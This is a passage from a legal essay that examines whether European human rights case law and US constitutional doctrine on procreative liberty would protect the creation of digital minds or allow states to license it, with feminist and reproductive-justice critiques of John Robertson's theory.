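The suffering of digital minds could count under Article 8 even though the minds do not yet exist. Austria defended its ban partly by raising concerns about the well-being of children conceived with donated eggs or sperm. On Robertson's reasoning, the ban protected none of those children from harm, but the Grand Chamber still treated their well-being as relevant. Draghici observes that human rights courts have weighed the welfare of children not yet born against the rights of would-be parents. The non-identity problem has had little influence on the Strasbourg court.

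The Grand Chamber also reasoned that assisted reproduction was changing so fast that the effects of a law might become apparent only after a considerable time, so it was understandable that states felt the need to "act with particular caution". Uncertainty therefore widens the state's latitude under *S.H.*, whereas it counts against the state under Robertson's presumption. The case for extending the court's reasoning to digital minds is strong, because doctors could at least observe children born through egg donation in other countries, while nobody has an agreed way to find out how a digital mind fares.

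Finally, the Grand Chamber held, following *Evans*, that a legislature may adopt absolute rules in important areas of private life to ensure legal certainty, so a state need not hear each applicant's case. A minimum design standard with no exceptions would therefore be acceptable in principle, even if it excluded some minds that would have lived well.

This last point seems to contradict *Dickson*, where the problem was the lack of any individual weighing. The cases differ partly because in *Evans* and *S.H.* a parliament had considered the competing interests and written a general rule. The policy in *Dickson* was a minister's, and the Court complained that Parliament had never assessed the interests at stake. The policy also left officials to decide individual requests, but set a threshold that made a real decision almost impossible. A licensing statute passed after serious debate would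 therefore be much safer from challenge than a minister's power to refuse permission except in special cases.

Four judges dissented in *S.H.*, and an objector could use their arguments. They pointed out that in a 1998 survey of 39 countries, only eight prohibited egg donation and five prohibited sperm donation, which looked to them like a consensus. They also thought it artificial for a judgment delivered at the end of 2011 to assess the law by conditions in 1999, when the Austrian Constitutional Court had upheld it. As for treatment abroad, they replied that if the ban protected children and mothers, the danger could not disappear when a couple crossed the border.

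The dissenters were right that the majority set a high standard for consensus. The majority conceded a "clear trend" towards allowing donation but declined to narrow Austria's margin of appreciation because the trend did not rest on settled principles. However, the dissenters' argument depends on national laws that permit the technique in question. No such laws exist for digital minds, so even the dissenters' approach would probably leave states wide latitude for some time.

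### Clear and consistent laws

The margin of appreciation is wide, but a badly made law can still breach Article 8. The law in *Costa and Pavan* was inconsistent, and *S.H.* requires a coherent legal framework that takes the different interests into account. Suppose a state let companies run millions of digital minds as workers under a light code of practice, but forbade an infertile couple to create and raise one. If Article 8 covered the couple's choice, the state would struggle to explain why concern for the welfare of digital minds justified the ban but not stricter rules for companies.

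A law must also be clear enough to follow. In *Ternovszky v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because midwives who assisted at home births faced a permanent threat of prosecution and no specific legislation made their legal position clear. In *Nedescu v. Romania* (2018), prosecutors had seized a couple's embryos from a clinic, and the couple could not recover them even with court orders in their favour. The interference had no basis in law, so it violated Article 8 whatever the state's reasons. Rules on digital minds are especially likely to be unclear, because a developer may not know whether a system is a mind. Birch's licence for work that carries a small risk of accidentally creating one would need to make clear to companies in advance which work it covers.

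### Recent decisions

France forbids a woman to use her dead partner's sperm or the couple's embryos to have a child. In *Baret and Caballero v. France* (2023), two widows wanted to send sperm or embryos to Spain, where posthumous conception is lawful, but French law also banned the export. The Court found no violation of Article 8. It gave special weight to France's political choice to ban the practice absolutely, because the question was a moral one, and accepted that the export ban stopped people from circumventing that choice. The second finding matters for digital minds because a program is much easier to move abroad than an embryo. A licensing law that did not restrict exports could achieve little, and the judgment suggests that Article 8 does not always forbid such restrictions.

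The Court also warned that France had reopened the question of whether its ban on posthumous conception still made sense when it extended assisted reproduction to single women and female couples in 2021. Another widow then asked the French courts to let her move embryos to Spain. According to *Post mortem medically assisted reproduction*, a summary published by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, she argued that the state could not consistently help single women and turn her away. The Conseil d'État rejected her appeal and held the ban compatible with the Convention.

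National courts sometimes read Article 8 more generously than Strasbourg does. Taylor Wessing's *A European Perspective #1* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an Austrian case brought by a healthy 36-year-old woman who wanted to freeze her eggs. Austrian law allowed this only if an illness or its treatment created a serious risk that she could not later conceive through intercourse. The Austrian Constitutional Court annulled the restriction under Article 8, twenty-six years after it had upheld the bans at issue in *S.H.* The cases differ because storing one's own eggs involves no donor and does not divide motherhood between two women. Still, the decision shows that a European constitutional court can find a restriction on reproductive technology unjustified even when the applicant has no medical need.

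In 2026, the High Court in England decided a group of cases about people who had embryos, eggs or sperm stored at fertility clinics but had not renewed their written consent within the fixed period the law required. Pein (2026), in *Embryos & “expired” consent*, reports that the judge found administrative failures and oversights by the clinics and granted relief in fourteen of the fifteen applications, so that the material could stay in storage for the applicants' use.

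The applicants succeeded through the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires courts to read legislation compatibly with the Convention so far as possible. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *High Court upholds patients' rights in embryo and gamete storage case*, this was their only route. The judge, as quoted by Today's Family Lawyer, held that the expiry of consent had interfered with each applicant's "opportunity to become a parent in the genetic sense". The decision left the consent rules in place but prevented people from losing their chance of a child because a clinic had mishandled the paperwork. If Article 8 covered a digital child, a regulator that lost an application or forgot to send a renewal notice might likewise have to correct its mistake.

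More recent Strasbourg rulings on reproduction have dealt with childbirth and parentage. In *C.P. v. Spain*, decided in June 2026, the Court accepted that the authorities could take a pregnant woman to hospital under escort, against her wish to give birth at home, because doctors had found a high risk to the life of her unborn child. Sud.ua's *The ECHR recognized the forced hospitalization of a pregnant woman* (2026) describes the choice of where and how to give birth as part of private life, which the state may interfere with in exceptional cases. The ruling shows that Article 8 can allow the state to prevent harm, even by physical compulsion, when there is specific medical evidence of danger, but it does not support a general licensing requirement.

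In its parentage rulings, the Court separates the method of reproduction from the treatment of the child. In *A.P. and R.P. v. Poland* (July 2026), Polish authorities had refused to register a boy's British birth certificate because it named two women as his parents. According to Sud.ua's *Poland refused to register the child of a same-sex couple*, the Court considered that this left him in legal uncertainty and that the authorities had not properly examined his interests. On the same day, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), the Court rejected a similar complaint from a family that had reported no practical difficulties. The protection also has limits, as in the six-to-one ruling, reported by Irish Legal News in *ECtHR*, that Italy could remove a woman from the birth certificate of a boy whom her partner had conceived by IVF in Spain.

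Draghici concludes from the older cases of this kind that states may outlaw a way of having children, but that once a child exists, the Court still protects the bonds that have formed. Similarly, a state could forbid the unlicensed creation of digital minds and still be limited in how it treats minds created that way. The Convention currently gives digital minds no rights, so any such limit would have to come from new law.

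Iliadou (2025), in *Medically assisted reproduction and the ECtHR*, describes the Court's approach as cautious and largely respectful of national restrictions. Later cases give little reason to revise that description.

### The Inter-American Court and the ban on IVF

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty to many Latin American states, was less deferential in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012). Costa Rica's constitutional court had struck down the country's IVF regulations in 2000, reasoning that the procedure destroyed embryos and so violated the right to life, and IVF became unavailable throughout the country. The Inter-American Court held by five votes to one that the ban violated several rights, including the rights to private life and to found a family. It found that an embryo outside the womb was not a person under the treaty, and that protecting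 embryos could not justify so severe a burden on infertile people. Draghici notes that the court treated infertility as a disability and held that states must give couples access to the techniques they need to overcome reproductive health problems.

The objector could cite this judgment against Metzinger's ban. Costa Rica defended a complete ban on a technology by citing the interests of beings whose moral status was disputed, and it lost. But Costa Rica's ban had closed the main medical route to genetic parenthood for couples who could not conceive otherwise. Much of the judgment rests on those couples' health and the ban's effects on their lives, whereas a ban on digital minds would leave every fertility treatment available. The judges also relied on medical evidence and many national laws to take a position on the embryo's status, and no court has comparable material on whether a computer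 system can suffer.

In *Parrillo*, by contrast, the European Court declined to decide when human life begins. It let Italy protect embryos, although the Court did not recognise them as holders of rights. European states may therefore limit a person's choices to protect something whose moral status is uncertain, at least where the choice is not about becoming a parent. Birch's licence for work on "sentience candidates" rests on the same idea.

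### Whether Article 8 could cover a digital mind

The cases repeatedly refer to the "decision to become genetic parents", which on its face excludes digital minds, as Robertson's genetic definition does. But this phrase need not be the outer limit of the right, because the Court used it in *Evans* to describe the applicant's claim, and genetic parenthood was the only kind she stood to lose. As the Court pointed out, she could still adopt a child or give birth to one conceived from donated eggs and sperm. The Council of Europe's *New thematic factsheet on reproductive rights* says that private life includes decisions "to have or not have a child or to become genetic parents", which lists having a child separately from becoming a genetic parent. A factsheet's wording is weak evidence, but Draghici reaches a similar conclusion from the case law, arguing that private life protects the decision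 to become a parent "not necessarily in a biological sense", since people who use donors or surrogates also sincerely intend to be parents.

An infertile woman who wants to raise a digital child could argue from these cases that the Court protects the wish to be a parent, no longer requires a genetic link, and includes personal development and self-determination in private life. Her argument is weakest where it treats a digital mind as a "child". Every parent in these cases wanted a human child, and the Court's description of private life in *S.H.* refers to relationships "with other human beings". The Court could remove that limit through evolving interpretation, as it changed the meaning of "man" and "woman", but probably only after many states had begun to treat digital minds as family members.

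Someone who wants to make a copy of herself would do better to rely on identity. If leftover embryos are part of a woman's identity because they contain her genetic material, a detailed scan of her brain must be too. Article 8 would then probably protect her against anyone who ran the scan without her consent, which supports the ban suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. *Evans* also supports this protection, since the Court gave as much respect to a man's refusal to become a parent as to a woman's wish to become one. A right to run her own scan is harder to derive, because the copy would be a separate individual from its first moment, and *Parrillo* shows that a decision can affect a person's identity without being hers alone to make.

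The broadest claim is that creating any digital mind can be a form of self-determination. This might engage Article 8, because the concept of private life is so broad, but it would give the creator very little protection. The Court narrows the state's margin of appreciation when a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and widens it when European states disagree or the question is morally sensitive. In *Parrillo*, it gave Italy a wide margin and stressed that the case did not concern a wish to become a parent. A hobbyist or engineer who makes minds for reasons other than parenthood would have a weaker claim than Parrillo, whose embryos at least came from her own body.

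Alice Margaria, whom Draghici quotes, argues that the Court has updated Article 8 to reflect advances in medicine mainly when deciding whether the article applies, and much less when deciding what states must do. Her criticism applies to all these arguments. Draghici replies that the rights do sometimes prevail, as in *Dickson* and the case of the seized embryos. Both are right. In the cases that applicants won, the state had refused to weigh their interests, contradicted itself or acted without a legal basis. The infertile woman who wants a digital child might win on one of those grounds, but she would be much less likely to win by arguing that the state had no right to require her to apply for permission.

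## The right to procreate in United States constitutional law

An American objector has nothing like Article 8 to rely on. The most promising provision is the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" or to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Fifth Amendment places similar limits on the federal government. The Supreme Court has used both clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment to protect decisions about having children. But almost all of these cases concerned people whom the state wanted to sterilise or who wanted to avoid having a child, and none established a right to use a particular technique for having one.

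The Supreme Court reads the due process clause as guaranteeing fair procedure and also as protecting some liberties whatever procedure the state follows. The second protection is called substantive due process. According to an essay on Portside, the doctrine's role in family life goes back to *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), in which the Court held that states may not interfere in certain decisions that belong to families and parents.

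### Strict scrutiny and rational basis review

The result of a constitutional challenge often depends on how closely judges examine the law. If the law restricts a fundamental right, they normally apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which most laws fail. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, so that it restricts the right no more than that interest requires. If no fundamental right is at stake, and the law does not discriminate on a ground such as race or sex, judges apply rational basis review, which most laws pass. The challenger must show that the law is not reasonably related to any legitimate aim, and judges may accept a reason that the legislature never gave.

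Under rational basis review, a legislature could defend Metzinger's proposed moratorium by pointing to the possibility that machines could suffer. Under strict scrutiny, the government would need evidence that the danger was real and an explanation of why inspections or design standards could not deal with it. Since there is no agreed test for machine suffering, the government would probably lose.

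But a rule that affects a fundamental right does not always trigger strict scrutiny. Americans have a fundamental right to marry, yet states require couples to get a licence first. In *Zablocki v. Redhail* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that required some parents who owed child support to get a judge's permission to marry, which the poorest could not get. The Court added that states may make reasonable rules that do not significantly interfere with the decision to marry. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a licence to create a digital mind, even if creating one were a fundamental right, as long as anyone who filled in a form received one. A licence that officials could refuse would face a more serious constitutional challenge.

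### Skinner and forced sterilisation

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise people whom officials considered mentally defective. Robertson pointed out in 2008 that the Court had never overruled this decision, though he thought the Court would decide the case differently today.

The Court took a more protective view in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma wanted to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery, under a law aimed at people with at least three convictions for certain felonies. Because the law exempted embezzlement, a man who stole chickens three times could be sterilised, but a clerk who embezzled the same amount three times could not. The Court unanimously held the law unconstitutional, and its main opinion relied on the equal protection clause. According to *Infertility* (1988), a report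 by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, the decision focused largely on this unequal treatment, but the importance of reproduction led the judges to apply strict scrutiny.

People now cite *Skinner* mainly for its description of procreation as "one of the basic civil rights of man". An opponent of licensing could rely on that broad language, but the facts were narrow, since Oklahoma planned to surgically sterilize a man. A state that refused someone permission to run a digital mind would not affect that person's ability to have children.

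Chief Justice Stone agreed with the result but relied on due process, because Oklahoma had given Skinner no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. An applicant for a licence could use Stone's opinion to demand a hearing, but it does not help someone who wants to avoid applying at all.

### Eisenstadt and the decision to "bear or beget"

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could not ban married couples from using contraceptives, because this invaded the privacy of marriage. *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972) extended the protection to unmarried people. Massachusetts let doctors and pharmacists supply contraceptives to prevent pregnancy, but only to married people. The Court found no rational ground for the distinction, so the law violated the equal protection clause even under the lenient rational basis test.

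*Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972) is famous for the statement that the right of privacy, if it means anything, protects individuals from unwarranted government intrusion into "the decision whether to bear or beget a child". The Court did not need this statement to decide the case, and such remarks, called dicta, do not bind later courts. The Court relied on the same line of cases when it recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), and repeated the idea in *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), a case on the sale of contraceptives.

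The phrase "whether to" covers decisions to have a child as well as decisions not to. But according to Robertson, the cases since the mid-1960s concern avoiding reproduction almost exclusively, and constitutional arguments about newer practices start from dicta or from inferences drawn from *Buck* and *Skinner*. A ban on contraception or abortion can force a woman to carry a pregnancy, whereas a ban on a laboratory technique does not put anyone's body to use. *Appropriate Aims*, an article from Duke University's law school on choosing embryos by their genes, uses this difference to criticize Robertson's argument that if a woman may end a pregnancy for any reason, she may also select an embryo for any reason. The article objects that the right to abortion rested partly on bodily integrity, which plays no role in selecting embryos.

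*Infertility* distinguishes the freedom *to* procreate, which concerns who may have children, from freedom *in* procreation, which concerns the choice of methods other than sex. *Skinner* supports the first. Someone who objects to licensing the creation of digital minds must rely on the second and show that it covers a method that does not produce a human being.

### Two lower-court cases on reproductive technology

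The clearest judicial support for procreative freedom comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. In *Lifchez v. Hartigan* (1990), a federal district court in Illinois considered a state law that made it a crime to experiment on a fetus unless the experiment was therapeutic for it. The law exempted IVF, but Dr Lifchez, who sued on behalf of infertility doctors, argued that they could not tell which of their other procedures were illegal.

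Judge Ann Williams struck the law down on two grounds, one of which was vagueness. The law did not define "experiment" or "therapeutic", and its sponsor had offered a dictionary definition that covered both testing a known truth and trying something new. Amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, was probably still an experiment in 1975, but by 1985 legislators were describing it as plainly lawful. Williams held that a law is too vague if the mere passage of time can turn an illegal act into a legal one. Requiring proof of intent did not solve the problem, because a doctor who cannot tell a test from an experiment cannot know whether he intends one.

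Her other ground was reproductive privacy. One of the procedures at risk was embryo transfer, in which doctors move an embryo from one woman's uterus to an infertile woman's. Williams thought it "no great leap of logic" to conclude that a right to prevent pregnancy with contraceptives includes a right to bring about pregnancy by medical means. She then reasoned that if the state had no compelling interest in preventing an abortion in the first three months, it had none in preventing these procedures.

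The second step relied on *Roe* and lost its authority when *Roe* was overruled. The vagueness ruling does not depend on any right to procreate, and it would be as much of a problem for drafters of a law on digital minds as the Strasbourg decisions on unclear laws are. Whether a system is one of Birch's "sentience candidates" depends on the current evidence, so the publication of a new study could make a program illegal to run. A regulator could avoid this by listing the covered systems in advance and giving developers notice before changing the list.

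*Gerber v. Hickman* (2002), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, points the other way. William Gerber was serving a sentence of 100 years to life in California and wanted to post his semen to a laboratory so that his wife could conceive. The prison refused, and the court ruled against him by six votes to five, holding that a right to procreate is fundamentally inconsistent with imprisonment. The majority accepted that *Skinner* protects prisoners from sterilisation, but denied that it lets them father children while in prison. The dissenters thought that posting a package would hardly interfere with his punishment. Gerber lost because he was a prisoner, so the case does not settle what free people may do. But it shows judges limiting *Skinner* to bodily interference when somebody asks to use a reproductive technique. In *Dickson*, by contrast, the Strasbourg court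 required the state to weigh the couple's wishes.

### The debate on a right to clone

Cloning raised an early question about whether the right extends to an entirely new way of making people. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, human cloning seemed possible, and several states banned it for reproduction. Cass Sunstein, a constitutional scholar, wrote two imaginary Supreme Court opinions for a 1998 collection on cloning, one recognising a right to clone and one rejecting it. He could write both because the precedents use broad language about procreation but rest on narrow facts. In *Is There a Constitutional Right to Clone?* (2002), he concluded that there is no such right, either for reproduction or for research.

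Robertson saw a case for a right to clone only when people were infertile, so he and Sunstein agreed that most people have no such right. Someone who wants to copy her own brain emulation has a weaker case than the infertile man Robertson had in mind, who wanted a human child that his wife would carry. Robertson also expected bioethics commissions, professional bodies and legislatures to settle most such questions, with courts playing a smaller role. That would suit supporters of licensing, who are asking legislatures to act.

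### Glucksberg, Dobbs and the "history and tradition" test

The most important test now comes from *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on assisted suicide. The Court said that substantive due process protects rights that are "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", and it required a "careful description" of the liberty claimed. The challengers claimed a liberty to choose how to die. The Court described their claim as a right to commit suicide with someone else's help, found that English and American law had disapproved of this for 700 years, and applied rational basis review.

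The Court took a more flexible approach in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which recognised a right to same-sex marriage. The majority wrote that history was a guide but did not set the outer limits of liberty. It asked whether there was a right to marry rather than whether there was a tradition of same-sex marriage.

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) returned to the stricter method. The Court looked at how the states treated abortion in 1868, found that most of them made it a crime, and overruled *Roe*. Laws on abortion now need only a rational basis. The Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group that litigates for abortion rights, objects in *Reproductive Rights Litigation Since Roe Fell* that the historical test ties liberty to a time when the law excluded many people from public life. Some of *Roe*'s opponents have doubts too. Mikochik (2025), a law professor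 who thinks the Court was right to overrule *Roe*, says the Court's "fixation on history" has turned substantive due process into "a petrified forest".

The majority in *Dobbs* said that its decision cast no doubt on precedents that do not concern abortion, because abortion alone destroys what *Roe* had called potential life. *Skinner* and *Eisenstadt* therefore remain good law. But in its list of these precedents, the majority described *Skinner* as establishing a right not to be sterilised without consent, a much narrower right than a basic civil right to procreate.

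### How the description of the right decides the result

The result of a history test depends on which tradition judges look for. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a man sought visits with his biological daughter, whose mother was married to another man. Justice Scalia asked whether American law had traditionally protected the natural father of a child conceived in adultery, and found that it had not. Justice Brennan, dissenting, asked whether it had traditionally protected parenthood, which it had. Scalia proposed that judges always use the most specific tradition they can identify, but only one other justice joined him on this point.

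Judges still define rights at different levels of generality. The Center for Reproductive Rights compares two recent cases on parents' control over their children's medical care. In one, a federal appeals court described the parents' claim as a right to treat children with particular medications, which it found to be a modern invention, and rejected their challenge to a ban on gender-affirming care for minors. In the other, a federal judge in Texas found a deeply rooted right of parents to make important decisions for their children and ruled for a parent who objected to confidential birth control for teenagers.

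The creator of a digital mind could ask a court to recognise any of several rights. The narrowest, freedom from forced sterilisation, would not help, because a licensing law does not affect anyone's fertility.

The right in *Eisenstadt* to decide whether to bear or beget a child seems more promising, but it probably doesn't cover creating a digital mind, which nobody bears or, in ordinary English, begets. A woman who meant to raise a digital child could argue that the word "child" should cover it. Judges who followed *Glucksberg* would be unlikely to read the words that broadly, particularly since they began as dicta.

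A right "to procreate" has a long history. In 1868 nobody needed an official's approval to conceive, but many states punished sex outside marriage, so a strict reading of the tradition might protect only married couples. The tradition also involved only human children. Someone who objects to licensing the creation of digital minds would have to persuade the judges to ask only whether there is a right to procreate, as the majority in *Obergefell* asked about marriage in general, and then to accept that making a digital mind is a form of procreation.

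A right described most literally as a right "to use IVF" fails the history test, since the first child conceived by IVF was born in 1978. Collins argues in *After Dobbs* that state bans on IVF would nevertheless violate a fundamental right to procreate and fail strict scrutiny. This is a good argument because IVF is a new means to an old end. Its users want a human baby to whom at least one of them usually has a genetic or gestational link, and people wanted that in 1868 too. Creating a digital mind changes the end as well as the means. A ruling in favour of IVF would therefore give creators of digital minds only limited help, while a ruling that IVF has no protection would leave them with almost no case.

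A right "to create a mind" would cover every digital mind, including those that a company makes for profit, but such a right has no history. A more abstract right, such as the freedom to shape one's own existence, does not solve the problem. The majority in *Dobbs* rejected a similar argument because, at a "high level of generality", it could also protect illegal drug use and prostitution.

An objector to licensing might do better to describe the right as one to become a parent without any biological tie, since Americans have long raised other people's children. But the legal history of this practice favours licensing. The first modern adoption statute, passed by Massachusetts in 1851, required a judge to be satisfied that the adoption was fit and proper.

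None of these descriptions has deep historical roots and also clearly covers the creation of digital minds. Under the present test, a federal court would probably apply rational basis review to a licensing law and uphold it. The doctrine could change if the Supreme Court's membership changes.

### IVF since Dobbs

Robertson predicted in 2008 that reversing *Roe* would not directly affect what people may do with embryos outside the body, but would encourage states to protect those embryos. His prediction has largely proved correct. Fox and Ziegler note in *The New Abortion* (2025) that *Dobbs* did not directly bear on IVF, because disputes about IVF do not generally rest on the federal Constitution. But the decision had large political effects. Anti-abortion groups turned to the claim that an embryo is a legal person from fertilisation, and some campaigned against IVF.

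In *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024), the Alabama Supreme Court held that couples whose frozen embryos had been destroyed could sue under a law on the wrongful death of a child. A hospital patient had wandered into an unsecured storage room, picked up containers of the embryos and dropped them when the cold burned her hand. After the ruling, several clinics stopped offering IVF. Macintosh (2024), in *Psychology and the Legislative Future of In Vitro Fertilization*, describes how quickly the state legislature responded with a law that protected patients and clinics from liability. The law did not settle whether an embryo is a child.

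Voters have protected IVF more reliably than the courts have. Macintosh cites a 2024 poll in which 86% of American adults wanted IVF to stay legal, compared with 63% in another poll who wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. She expects IVF to remain legal across the country, partly because people prefer existing arrangements. That preference might also help creators of digital minds, since American developers have not needed a licence to build AI systems.

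According to Fox and Ziegler, the Right to IVF Act and similar bills stalled in a divided Congress. They propose both a federal law that would stop states from banning IVF and licences for fertility clinics, sperm banks and egg banks. Their proposal combines a right of access with a licensing system, which is awkward for anyone who thinks reproductive freedom rules out licences.

Some state constitutions protect more than the federal one. In a review of the four years after *Dobbs*, the Center for Reproductive Rights (2026) reports that the highest courts of Wyoming, North Dakota and Oklahoma have found at least some protection for abortion in their own constitutions. The Wyoming court relied on a 2012 amendment that guarantees adults the right to make their own healthcare decisions. An IVF patient could rely on that amendment too, but it would do little for someone who wanted to create a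 digital mind, because that is not healthcare.

Another argument relies on the federal Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Putting Dobbs on Ice*, uses it to defend the right to destroy frozen embryos. A developer could try the same argument if a state seized or shut down a digital mind. But the argument treats the mind as the developer's property, which makes it hard for the developer to claim to be its parent as well.

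Procedural due process offers creators more modest protection. Stanford Law School's *Reproductive Due Process* points out that, even where no fundamental right exists, the government must follow fair procedures when it deprives people of a recognised liberty or property interest. Someone who already held a licence to create digital minds would probably have such an interest, and could expect notice and a hearing before a regulator revoked the licence. A first-time applicant would have a weaker claim, unless the statute entitled everyone who met its conditions to a licence.

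## Feminist and reproductive justice criticisms of procreative liberty

American judges could refuse to recognise a right to create digital minds simply because it has no history. Feminist critics of Robertson's theory instead ask why having children matters, and who benefits when the law protects only a freedom from interference. Few want to abolish the right to have children. They wrote about surrogacy, fertility clinics and welfare policy, so applying their arguments to digital minds means extending them.

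### Children as the object of a right

The theologian Maura Ryan published *The Argument for Unlimited Procreative Liberty* in 1990, four years before *Children of Choice*. She was answering writers, including Robertson in his earlier articles, who thought people should be free to have children by whatever means they chose. Ryan objected that this turns the freedom to procreate into a right to acquire a child, often one of a particular kind, and she holds that nobody can be entitled to another person. She also valued the family as a place where people accept one another unconditionally, and such acceptance may be harder for parents who have ordered a child to their specifications.

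Robertson has a partial answer, because the right he defends is a right against interference. A right to marry only obliges the state to stand aside, so it does not turn a husband or wife into an object. But a child or a digital mind cannot refuse to be created, as a person can refuse a marriage proposal. Ryan's worry about specifications is also more serious for digital minds, because parents who use donated eggs may choose among donors, but a developer tries to decide what the mind will want. Gilbert Meilaender's article in the Washington and Lee Law Review's *Symposium on John A. Robertson's Children of Choice* (1995) is titled "Products of the Will", a phrase that describes most digital minds better than most children.

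Robertson protects procreation mainly because of its place in the parents' identity, which raises a related difficulty. *Children as Projects and Persons* (2009) opens with someone whose life revolves around climbing Everest. On one standard reading of liberalism, the climber deserves no extra money or leave from work, however much the climb means to them. The climber also needs a permit from Nepal. If children mattered to the law only as their parents' projects, parents would seem to have no better claim than the climber. Children are different because they are persons, whose interests can count against their parents as well as for them. A creator who wants the protection parents receive must therefore say that the digital mind is more than a project, and accept that its interests may limit what he can do.

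### Race, poverty and state control

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts reviewed Robertson's *Children of Choice* in *Social Justice, Procreative Liberty, and the Limits of Liberal Theory* (1995). Robertson had written that his approach did not ignore "the social dimension", but that social claims would seldom be strong enough to limit a person's choice. Roberts replied that defining liberty only as freedom from state interference makes most social claims irrelevant to it.

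Callahan and Roberts (1996), in *A Feminist Social Justice Approach to Reproduction-Assisting Technologies*, gave evidence of what such a theory leaves out. Women of all races in the United States seemed equally likely to use drugs in pregnancy, but Black women were nearly ten times as likely as others to be reported to child welfare agencies. Regulators approved the contraceptive implant Norplant in December 1990, and judges almost immediately tried to make it a condition of probation for women convicted of child abuse. All of those women were on welfare, and three-quarters belonged to minorities. Among women seeking help with infertility, white women were twice as likely as Black or Hispanic women to get specialised treatment.

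A woman who cannot afford treatment has the same negative liberty as one who can, because the state stops neither of them. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), holding that the government could pay for poor women's childbirth without paying for their abortions. The Court said the government may not put obstacles in a woman's path but "need not remove those not of its own creation". Callahan and Roberts start instead from the relationships and social positions that shape what people can choose. They compare persons to knots in a net, because a knot cannot exist without its connections. On their view, respecting a woman requires both leaving her alone and attending to the conditions she needs to thrive.

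Roberts also criticises direct state action. *Procreative Justice Reconceived* summarises her account of welfare policies that punished Black women for having children, which she traces to a prejudice that Black women are inadequate mothers whose irresponsible childbearing keeps racial and class inequality going. This history is the best support for the fear behind the objection to licensing, because it shows that officials who control reproduction may use that power against groups they despise. But many of the abuses that Callahan and Roberts describe came through prosecutions, probation orders and child welfare reports, which all act after the fact, so an objector who prefers liability to licensing cannot assume that liability will be fairer.

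### Whether the theory is neutral

Robertson dismisses many feminist worries about surrogacy as "symbolic", meaning they express a contested moral view and identify no tangible harm. Callahan and Roberts reply that belonging to a subordinate group harms people in measurable ways, such as lower pay, more violence and higher infant mortality. If assisted reproduction helps keep such groups subordinate, it contributes to those harms.

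They add that Robertson's starting point, that having children is central to a person's identity, is a contested moral view. He does not protect every choice that somebody finds central, since he excludes parents who use genetic tests to have a disabled child. In her review, Roberts asks why having a deaf child should matter less to a deaf parent's identity than having a hearing child does to a hearing parent's. The second premise of the objection to licensing also depends on a contested moral view. Anyone who says that creating a digital mind is procreation, or that it is not, has to explain what is valuable about having children and defend the answer.

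Callahan and Roberts also deny that preventing harm is the only good reason to limit liberty. The law makes children go to school, and it stops a homeless person from sleeping in an empty summer cottage even if she would leave it in better condition than she found it. If they are right, a legislature could forbid designing a miserable digital mind without first solving the non-identity problem.

### Rao on what the Constitution protects

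Rao thinks that procreative liberty has merit as an ethical principle but fails as a constitutional one, partly because the Supreme Court's cases give it little support. She also argues that Robertson's single principle obscures other interests the Constitution protects, including bodily integrity and parents' autonomy.

A commercial creator could claim little once these interests are separated. Suppose a state refuses a company permission to run a new kind of digital mind. The refusal does not touch anyone's body, and parental autonomy is of little use to the company because it mainly concerns how people raise the children they already have. The company is left with its wish to buy hardware and sell a product. That is freedom of contract, which the Supreme Court stopped protecting strongly in 1937. Rao's complaint that Robertson is really protecting freedom of contract was about human reproduction,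 but it applies more clearly to a firm that sells the labour of digital minds than to a couple who pay a surrogate, because the couple at least want a child.

### The three rights of reproductive justice

In the mid-1990s, while academics were debating Robertson's book, a group of Black women including the activist Loretta Ross coined the term "reproductive justice". Ross and the historian Rickie Solinger later described it as a movement that "splices reproductive rights with social justice" (quoted in *Locating Men in Sexual and Reproductive Health, Rights, and Justice*). Its core rights are the right not to have a child, the right to have a child, and the right to raise children in safe and healthy surroundings. Its supporters also demand bodily autonomy for everyone.

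The founders of reproductive justice were dissatisfied with the language of choice. *Abortion access in the Americas* says that mainly white feminist organisations relied on choice and a negative right of privacy, and neglected the positive right to healthcare. *Queering reproductive access*, which applies the framework to fertility treatment, argues that legal rights are meaningless unless people can get care.

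Robertson's theory covers the rights to have and not to have children as freedoms from interference, but it has no real counterpart to the right to raise children in safe conditions. If a landlord leaves lead paint on the walls of a child's bedroom, the state has not interfered with anyone's decision to have children, so procreative liberty is intact. A supporter of reproductive justice would say that the parents' rights are not secure until somebody removes the paint.

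### Robertson's reply

Robertson answered Roberts in *Reproduction and Rights* (1995) by distinguishing questions about rights from questions about policy. He wrote that broad speculation about a practice's eventual effects on society and relations between men and women may not justify limiting a fundamental right, though it may well help to decide whether public policy should be punitive. He also warned that governments have done many evil things in the name of protecting social relationships, citing *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation.

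Robertson's warning is a good one, and Roberts's own evidence supports it, since the judges who ordered women to use Norplant presumably thought they were protecting society. But Roberts was not asking people to give up rights. Her review notes that scholars of race had criticised other radical lawyers for underestimating the importance of rights to the struggle for racial justice. According to Robertson, she compared their disagreement to arguing over whether a glass is half full or half empty.

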